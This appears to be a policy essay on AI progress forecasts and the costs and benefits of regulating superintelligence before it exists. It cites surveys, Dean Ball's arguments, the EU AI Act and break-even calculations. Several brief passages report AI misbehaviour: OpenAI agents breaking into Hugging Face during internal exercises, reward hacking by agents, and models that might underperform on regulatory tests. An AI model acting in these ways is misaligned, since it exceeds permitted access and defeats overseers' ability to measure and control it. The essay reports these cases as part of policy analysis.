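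Academics also had a social reason to keep quiet. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises such scenarios in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Yudkowsky had described this fear of looking foolish eight years earlier, and some of the people best placed to judge still felt it.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to the views of the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on self-improvement, and others through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who dismiss the idea are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it.

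The participants' answers about what would change their minds are more useful. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Others proposed an AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, one that could train a small language model almost unaided, or one that made AI researchers ten times as productive. This last milestone sounded decisive in 2025. By November 2026 staff at Anthropic believed they had passed it, but the company's AI progress had sped up far less than tenfold, and the milestone's significance was in dispute.

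In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey fourteen months earlier had put the date at 2060.

The same survey also shows that such dates are a weak basis for government planning, because they depend mostly on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some questions about tasks and others about when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks.

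The early end of the range matters more for policy than the median does, because danger might arrive before slow measures are ready. In the same 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

The newest large survey dates from December 2024 and covered over 1,000 researchers with papers at top conferences (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Their median forecast for when AI would solve a great unsolved problem of mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that forecast.

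### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, made the most prominent of the November revisions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two kinds of system. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it would be close to a superintelligence. All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

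Their main reason is METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple projections. One extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, and reaches a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI, and gives late 2027. A third extends the productivity gains reported by staff, and gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up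 in May.

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Nearly all depend on METR's report or on data from Anthropic, which cover one company over a short period. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, most of these dates shift later. The group published in a hurry because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it doubted that they would change the overall conclusion.

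Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. According to Croxton, the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

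thezvi's advice is that a plan should not need more time than this, and should not fall apart if 2027 passes quietly. That is sound. A government that spent everything on an emergency in 2027 would be badly placed if the emergency came in 2031.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 the project pushed its forecasts later, predicting superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 it was moving them earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)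 moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group also changed its forecasting method. It had relied on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would mean full automation, or whether any length would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore uses estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

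Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, but an official who followed this group closely would have heard 2027, then 2034, then quite possibly 2027 again within twenty months. The original scenario has held up better than the revision. Todd cites the group's own estimate that AI has moved 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* described.

Todd scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own. He had joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters about AI. The panel expected much slower progress than company leaders did, as Gizmodo reported. On the two benchmarks in the table below, Todd forecast faster progress than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too low.

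| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
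| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts, and that they and AI experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When a leader promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

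AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses. AI did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025 or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and it did not join the workforce that year in the way OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted.

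Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a very small and unrepresentative sample, and the one about code largely came true, though late, at least inside Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code. The prediction about radiologists is more instructive because it concerned what would happen to a profession. AI capabilities have recently advanced faster than forecast, but forecasts of when AI would replace workers have tended to be too early, even though people have paid for AI sooner than expected.

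Forecasters' recent tendency to underestimate AI progress may not continue. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an early survey of AI experts against events and found that six milestones came sooner than the experts' median forecast and six came later. Todd attributes much of his own error to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had just learned to trust the faster trend would predict too much progress.

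### The case for a slower path

The best-known statement of the sceptical view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people and organisations had to learn new ways of working. On this view, the effects of a better model will also spread slowly, and governments will have time to respond as they appear.

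Kapoor later sketched how this could be true of AI research too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, adapts two of these sketches. In one, the tasks that AI can't automate, such as devising whole new research programmes, hold back everything else. In the other, every time AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs some new contribution that AI can't yet make. AI might then improve very quickly while people remain central to the work.

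In early 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI were wildly wrong. He quoted with approval the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of people who fear AI doom had failed almost without exception.

Results in 2026 have contradicted part of this case. The forecasts' record is much better than Mock claimed. The doubt that language models could produce important new ideas has turned out to be even more mistaken. One of the PhD students Field and colleagues interviewed did not think current models could have groundbreaking ideas, and Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that proved right about AI's progress in mathematics. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Sceptics can still answer that proofs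 are unusually easy to check, unlike the choice of a research programme.

The claim about slow adoption still holds. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. The $100 billion in revenue is remarkable for two young companies but is less than a thousandth of the world's output. Some participants at the CSET workshop expected that AI that excels at AI research would still need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. That delay would give governments time to act.

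Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with unemployment. It helps much less with loss of control, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research before releasing them to customers. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during internal exercises, so the break-in did not depend on wider adoption.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

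The CSET workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, including Kapoor and the AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not resolve this disagreement.

Participants with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and the other expected progress to level off while AI was still worse than people at some important things. Each group's assumptions let it explain why contrary evidence would prove temporary.

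The same evidence can fit both a forecast that AI progress will plateau and a forecast that it will explode. Suppose a model programs well but is clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects a plateau sees a sign that the model lacks general intelligence, while someone who expects an explosion blames the software that connects the model to the computer and predicts that performance will jump once engineers fix it. Or suppose AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. Those who expect an explosion think the rest will soon follow, and faster, while those who expect a plateau think AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, so rapid progress through them only brings the next obstacle closer. If nobody has yet seen a limit, there may be none, or AI may not have reached it.

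The finding is a little too pessimistic. METR's report changed minds considerably, although the people who moved most conspicuously had already thought an explosion likely at some point. Some observations would also count against one side more than the other. If researchers keep finding new work that only people can do, companies should be able to see it in how their staff spend their time. It would count heavily against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if new human-only tasks kept replacing the ones AI took over. If the number of such tasks shrank for a year and no new ones appeared, that would be hard to reconcile with Kapoor's second sketch.

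Governments that want to act at a set threshold instead of relying on a forecast will find it hard to define one, as one forecaster told Field and colleagues. A precise threshold, such as a score on a named benchmark, is easy to check but becomes a less reliable sign of danger over time. A vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", remains relevant to the danger, but nobody can say when a company has crossed it.

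### The indicators, and who holds them

Toner and colleagues list measurements that would narrow the uncertainty without settling the question. Outsiders can collect some of them by testing models. The most practical is the length of the tasks AI can complete, which METR already tracks. Two other measurements would also help: how well AI handles work where the goal is vague and success is hard to judge, and whether it can learn new facts and skills on the job as people do. Few good tests of either existed in January 2026.

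Toner and colleagues rank four kinds of AI research work from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of benchmarks for engineering and experiments but none for ideas or strategy. AI might start to succeed at strategy only shortly before it could do everything, so a test of strategy could give very little warning. They suggest measuring how quickly AI progresses from each kind of work to the next, which should give an earlier but rougher warning.

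The companies hold most of the rest:

- how they divide spending between staff, AI agents and computing power
- which researchers they hire and which they lay off
- how large a task they hand to AI, and how often a person steps in
- what new kinds of work their researchers take on as AI takes over the old
- how far their best internal model is ahead of the best one they sell
- how much less computing power they need each year to train a model to the same standard
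- what their own researchers think is happening

These indicators describe real work, unlike a benchmark, but some would change late. A company might stop relying on its human researchers well before its hiring figures showed it. Toner and colleagues single out researchers' impressions and measurements of research progress as especially valuable and fairly easy to collect. In January 2026, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more since, but they still decide what to disclose. Stronger reporting requirements could fill some of the gaps.

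Even the tests that outsiders run depend on the companies' cooperation. Twenty of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that could substantially speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep it for themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for keeping it were that selling it would help competitors and that the computing power would be worth more in the company's own research. METR and other outside testers can't measure a model that its developer won't let them use, so public benchmark results could look unremarkable while the best systems got much further ahead.

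## Can good policy be made before the technology exists?

Even if a government knew that superintelligence would arrive in 2040, it might have no idea what to do, because nobody could tell it how the system would work, who would build it or how it would go wrong. Many people have opposed early policy for this reason, including some who take the danger seriously.

### The White House report of 2016

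In October 2016, the Obama administration took an official position on superintelligence in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. It described the idea of an intelligence explosion, noted that such growth might not be possible, and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy."

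The council thought superintelligence was distant, and it also argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, officials should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund some research on longer-term ones. It expected that dealing with today's smaller risks would build the capacity to deal with larger ones.

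The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints many of those about long-term risk. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics that were ready for funding: overseeing systems when human feedback is scarce, making sure they don't resist interruption, stopping them from gaming their objectives, and working out what users value. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers work on alignment before serious problems occurred.

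Other respondents thought the subject was a distraction. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI, saying that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". In 2026, however, OpenAI agents went outside those parameters when they broke into Hugging Face.

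The two camps were much closer on policy than on the danger. The AAAI called for urgent research to make AI safer, and even suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. MIRI, which feared superintelligence more than almost anyone, recommended against broad regulation. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* reports that the White House saw no need for it either. The council's claim therefore fitted what people were asking for in 2016.

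Bostrom's list has proved largely accurate. Gaming an objective, now usually called reward hacking, is a common fault of AI agents in 2026, and researchers identified it before those agents existed. They haven't solved it in the ten years since, but some useful knowledge was available in advance.

President Obama gave a more relaxed reason for waiting in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes. He thought it somewhat prudent to choose benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it took three to five decades to develop, he said, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out."

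His officials did ask researchers what to look for. Some suggested a system that could handle broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all the housework a person can. Others suggested a single method that could do the work of many specialised ones, or a system that could apply what it learned in one task to many new ones. Large language models largely met the last two criteria within about seven years.

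### Where the policies differ

The council's claim holds for measures that are worthwhile even if AI never surpasses people. Examples include hiring technical staff, tracking progress in AI, researching how to make software reliable, and securing important computers. A government that protected its networks against human hackers in 2016 would also have been safer from AI hackers in 2026.

The claim does not hold for measures that are useful only if very powerful AI arrives. Nobody would develop a way to verify what happens inside foreign data centres, or negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, to improve online privacy. Because these measures also have some of the longest lead times, they most needed an early start, and the council's advice was least reliable for them.

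In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2016) gave another example within weeks. The White House had recommended transparency about how federally funded state and local AI systems make decisions. Hibbard expected AI eventually to do every job better than people, so he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He also wanted the government to look for powerful AI systems as hard as it looks for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He argued that companies couldn't simply be trusted, since Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software.

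A disclosure law passed in 2016 would have produced a lot of useless paperwork, because the systems of the time were so limited. But it would also have given the government ten years of practice at collecting and reading disclosures, which would be valuable now.

Even where concern about superintelligence doesn't change which policies a government adopts, it should affect how much the government spends on them. The US federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. It could follow advice to put some money into long-term safety by spending a thousandth of that sum or half of it, and the right amount depends on how likely the danger is.

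### Why safety researchers held back in 2017

Even among people working on AI safety, the usual view in 2017 was that only research was useful and that approaching politicians should wait. Freitas-Groff asked whether the field should reach out to the public and collected the reasons for this view in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

One argument against engaging governments early was that advocates had nothing to ask for. Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so nobody could tell a legislature what to require. This was a good argument against safety standards, but it didn't apply to everything advocates might request. Bostrom and Goodfellow had asked for research money a year earlier, precisely because nobody knew how to make AI safe. Freitas-Groff suggested other goals that didn't depend on solving alignment, including institutions that could deal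 with later problems and better coordination among the main developers.

Another worry was that rules might bind only the careful developers and leave development to reckless ones. The risk is real if a rule is costly and a company can avoid it by moving abroad. It is much smaller for a rule that requires companies to report what they are doing, and it doesn't arise when a government funds research.

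The researchers also compared AI safety in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900, when the harm lay almost entirely in the future. The comparison supports early engagement more than they intended. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. A government in 1900 couldn't have designed a sensible carbon tax, but it could have paid somebody to measure carbon dioxide in the air, which nobody did continuously until 1958. The comparison also got the timing wrong. Climate change was still a distant prospect nine years after 1900, whereas by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them.

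### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know which changes to make. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and daily habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could do something about dust, but it couldn't have predicted how cars would change cities.

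People who oppose early AI policy often cite only the first half of this dilemma. Rachel Lomasky, who works in AI, argued in Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (2018) that it was "far too soon" to form AI policy and that planning for real machine intelligence was futile. She noted that a medical journal had imagined a computer therapist treating several hundred patients an hour in 1966, but that fifty years later the apps that did this were little more than toys. Yet by June 2026, about eight years after her essay, Illinois had banned AI mental-health services, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

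The second half of the dilemma was also becoming visible by then. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball warned that companies were building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they could sell AI to the whole world. If the government kept restricting the release of new models, he thought, investors might panic, and the damage could spread to nuclear power, natural gas and battery projects that depended on demand from AI. Ball was arguing against the restrictions, but his warning also shows how much harder AI had become to restrain since 2016, when no such investments were at stake.

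Collingridge recommended that governments make decisions that are easy to reverse and constantly look for signs that they were wrong, instead of waiting. This approach suits most AI policy, since a legislature can repeal a bad reporting rule, but it is much less suited to the decision to build a superintelligence, which people might not be able to reverse.

### Ball's argument from path dependence

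Ball makes a more careful case for waiting than Lomasky did, because he expects superintelligence. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. That September he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was more than 80%. He still thought most proposals to regulate it were premature.

His main reason is path dependence, which means that early choices limit later ones. Once a law creates an agency and companies hire staff to comply with it, many people have an interest in keeping the law, even if it turns out to be bad. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises three mistakes that Ball fears. Lawmakers might address the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is a few companies becoming too powerful. They might use the wrong tool, regulating individual models when they should regulate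 companies. Or they might rely on the wrong institution, such as an agency that ends up serving the AI industry.

Open models illustrate the first mistake. Ball thinks letting anyone download powerful AI might stop a handful of companies from dominating everyone else. A law written to prevent rogue AI could easily make open models impractical, and so help cause the concentration of power that Ball fears more. But he also allows that open models might turn out to be terrible, and argues that nobody knows yet.

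His other example is an AI system that can learn on the job, such as one that takes digital control of a construction machine it has never seen and works out how to drive it. The system might do this by keeping an enormous record of its recent experience in view, in which case existing approaches to oversight would mostly still work. Or it might permanently change itself with everything it learned. In that case, a safety test would describe only the system as it was on the day of the test, and regulators would need quite different rules. Ball didn't want to commit the law to either possibility.

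Ball makes an exception for problems that people understand well. Mathematicians know that large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so governments and companies have been introducing replacements before such computers exist. He puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same category. He therefore accepts early action in principle, and the disagreement is about how well anyone understands the risks from superintelligence.

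Wiblin replied that the facts about AI will keep changing, so there will never be a perfect moment to regulate. A government that starts early can also see how a rule works and improve it each year. But legislatures often pass a law and then neglect it, as Wiblin acknowledged.

Path dependence is a weaker argument for waiting than it first appears, because doing nothing also has effects that are hard to reverse. Companies that grow up without disclosure rules build their business around secrecy and then have money to defend it. Ball also argues that there is little point in adapting ageing institutions to deal with AGI, because AGI will transform government, but those institutions are the only ones that could manage the transition.

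Much of the disagreement is about how much certainty a policy requires, rather than how much is known. Ball wouldn't impose a policy on millions of people if he were only 60% or 70% confident in some picture of the future. Someone who thinks AI might permanently escape human control would act on far less certainty, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Ball thinks a model is unlikely to decide to harm humanity, and Wiblin suspects that people's judgements on this question predict their views on AI policy better than anything else does.

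### How Ball changed his mind

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have regulated catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Ball attacked the first version in an essay called "California's effort to strangle AI". He thought it was too early to settle who should be liable for harm, was unsure exactly which catastrophes to expect, and disliked the bill's use of training compute to decide which models it covered. Late amendments brought him closer to supporting the bill, but he still opposed it. The governor vetoed it.

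About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers. Ball soon concluded that superhuman programming or mathematics was near. He also came to understand the bill's supporters better. In 2025 he backed its successor, SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

Ball considers the delay harmless, since no catastrophe happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is weak evidence, because the bill concerned rare disasters, and a year without one was likely whether or not it passed. The timing is more informative. One new model changed Ball's view of what AI would soon do, and California then needed about another year to pass a fairly modest law. That is a long time to wait if the next unexpected advance is bigger.

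In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written for Hyperdimensional in early 2026, Ball took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but opposed binding technical standards for AI research done by AI, mainly because he doubted that officials could design good ones. He thought trusting the companies was the best option available, but that somebody should check whether they were following their own safety plans. He compared a disclosure law without audits to a world in which Walmart publishes its income and nobody is allowed to inspect its books.

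Auditors may not know enough either. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Scholl adds in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that private auditors have reason to please their customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their packages of loans, and went to another agency if one refused to give the top rating.

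By June 2026 the federal government had intervened far more drastically than Ball had feared California would. It had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew how a company could get a model approved. He doubted that officials could write a good standard soon, and thought one published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

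Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in selling its models, though he wrote that the views were his own. Some of what he wrote also counts against waiting. He said people in and around the administration had been wrong to spend the previous year playing down catastrophic risks. He also recalled that people in AI policy had been arguing for three years that officials should learn about the risks early so that they wouldn't overreact later. The officials who made the decisions were mostly new to the subject, and they turned to one of the strongest powers available with no standard for using it.

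Ball doesn't expect things to become calmer. In October 2026 he told an audience at Harvard that much of AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In the essay version of the talk, Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, he predicts a series of overlapping urgent problems. If that is right, governments that wait will know more about the technology but have less time to think about it.

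### Rules that aged badly

The European Union's AI Act is the best test of the knowledge argument, because the EU tried to write a comprehensive law while the technology was changing. *A Moving Target* (Leicht, 2025) describes what went wrong. The drafters began by regulating particular uses of AI. Then general-purpose models arrived, which people could use for almost anything, and the drafters added a late section on them. That section relied partly on how much computing power was used to train a model and on checks before release. Developers then found they could make models much more capable by letting them compute for longer when answering, and began releasing them in frequent small updates. The EU had to adjust the rules again through a Code of Practice.

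Training compute appealed to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before a model exists. SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and SB 53 has a compute threshold too. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful each year as training becomes more efficient. If software efficiency triples annually, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, developers can reach the same level of ability with a twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. They could then train a dangerous model with far less compute than the threshold. Leicht thought in 2025 that SB 1047's threshold would already have been an unreliable way to identify the most advanced models.

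Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, partly does this. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the bill's strictest rules would cover developers that have over $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Such a test would still work if training methods changed completely. It could miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build powerful AI, so it works best while advanced AI remains expensive.

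Rules can also fail to address a danger because they apply too late. Ball expects companies to make their most important decisions about self-improving AI while using the systems internally, before release. A law that applies only at release would miss those decisions. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering risks from internal use.

The parts of these laws that aged worst were guesses about how developers would build AI. Duties to disclose risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers depend much less on them. Leicht supports these duties but thinks they are too small for the problem. He also thinks they are bad politics, because a politician who calls AI the riskiest technology in history and then proposes only a reporting requirement is not very persuasive. Leicht also considers laws that take effect only when AI passes some test, but developers could make a model underperform on the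 test, and voters give little credit for a law that has not yet taken effect.

Leicht concluded that nobody knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. But he thought urgent action might become necessary at any time, so he opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop. He also conceded that it may be too late to regulate a new kind of AI once it has clearly proved important.

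### What ignorance justifies

Governments can usefully hire experts, fund research and find out what AI companies are doing before superintelligence exists, because all of these reduce their ignorance about it. Until they know more, they have good reason to hold off on writing detailed safety standards for a system nobody has built, or founding an agency on one guess about how it will work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation now while building the government's ability to regulate later.

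A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge. A legislature can prohibit such a system without knowing how to make it safe, but it must define what it is prohibiting, which is difficult for the same reasons that setting compute thresholds is.

Ignorance doesn't automatically favour letting companies proceed, either. If nobody can specify what would make a superintelligence safe, its developer can't know that it is safe. Ball replies that people learn how to make AI safe by using it widely, much as they learned cybersecurity only after software existed. That works well for faults that show up in ordinary use and do limited damage, but not if the first serious failure can't be undone.

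## What does it cost to wait?

Waiting to learn more about superintelligence helps a government only if it still has time to act on what it learns. The period between a convincing sign of danger and the danger itself must be longer than the time it takes to put the necessary measures in place.

### How long governments take

Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, and that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Recent experience mostly supports his first claim.

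The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reports that CAISI still had only about $15 million in 2026, three years after it was founded, and would need at least $84 million a year to do the work the Trump administration has given it.

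The US government was unprepared in 2026 when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. People had predicted this for over a year, according to IFP, yet the White House had to put together a task force in the days after the release, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

Laws can be slow even when few people object to them. In 2024, two senators proposed a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, and they had to reintroduce it in February 2026 (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). The bill would only authorise voluntary standards. FedScoop reports that a similar bill, with $20 million a year for CAISI, won unanimous support in a House committee. More ambitious laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first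 duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

Treaties with inspections are usually slower still. Formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the treaty came into force in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and started inspections in 1988. But New START, a later treaty on nuclear weapons, came into force less than two years after talks began in 2009, partly because the two sides could build on inspection methods from an earlier treaty. Preparation done long before anyone is ready to sign an agreement can therefore shorten the time needed to put it in place.

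In Chan and colleagues' fast scenario, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A government that waited for full automation before acting would have time to expand an existing agency or activate a law it had already passed, but not to repeat the EU's four years of lawmaking. There would be time for a treaty only if the inspection methods already existed.

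Chan and colleagues end by warning that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. One reason is that people who no longer do the research could lose the skill to notice when it goes wrong. Another is that some defences depend on slow physical work. For example, a virus designed with AI spreads by itself, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

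Governments might have longer to act than this suggests. AI could help officials work faster, and they would have more time if it became superhuman only in narrow fields at first. Even after some measures became impossible, a government could still order a data centre to shut down.

### Precaution, expected value and options

Even if waiting is risky, a government has to decide how much to do now. People who argue about this often use different decision rules.

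Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports cheap preparation but doesn't specify how much to spend. Under a stricter version, developers may not build a system until they have shown that it is safe. Bengio comes close to this when he writes that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI.

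The stricter version is hard to apply when both choices are dangerous. If superintelligence could cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, nobody can show that doing without it is safe either.

A policy's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this standard, the best policy is the one with the highest total, even if it sometimes turns out badly. The method is weak for superintelligence because most of the numbers are guesses.

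Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $500 billion. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real and the restriction would save $2 trillion, and an 80% chance that it would save nothing. Imposing it today would save $400 billion on average, for an average net loss of $100 billion. A government that could first find out whether the danger was real, and restrict AI only if it was, would have a 20% chance of a net gain of $1.5 trillion, or $300 billion on average.

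It can do that only if it has inspectors and working verification tools by then, so having them ready would be worth up to $300 billion. If there were only an even chance of learning the answer in time, they would be worth $150 billion. This is a reason to prepare a restriction but wait to impose it, which is roughly what IFP recommended in August 2026 when it proposed developing verification with China before either country had decided to slow down. It is also a reason against building a superintelligence early, since that may be irreversible.

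### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how likely dangerous AI has to be before a measure is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous systems arrive, *d* the amount by which the measure cuts the chance of disaster if they do, *V* the loss in a disaster and *C* the cost of the measure. On expected value, the measure pays if

*p* × *d* × *V* > *C*

IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter, or $840 million over ten years. Suppose that, if dangerous systems arrive, this spending cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 10% to 9%. One percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion, so the programme's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of such systems arriving is more than 8.4%. Many forecasters now think the chance is much higher.

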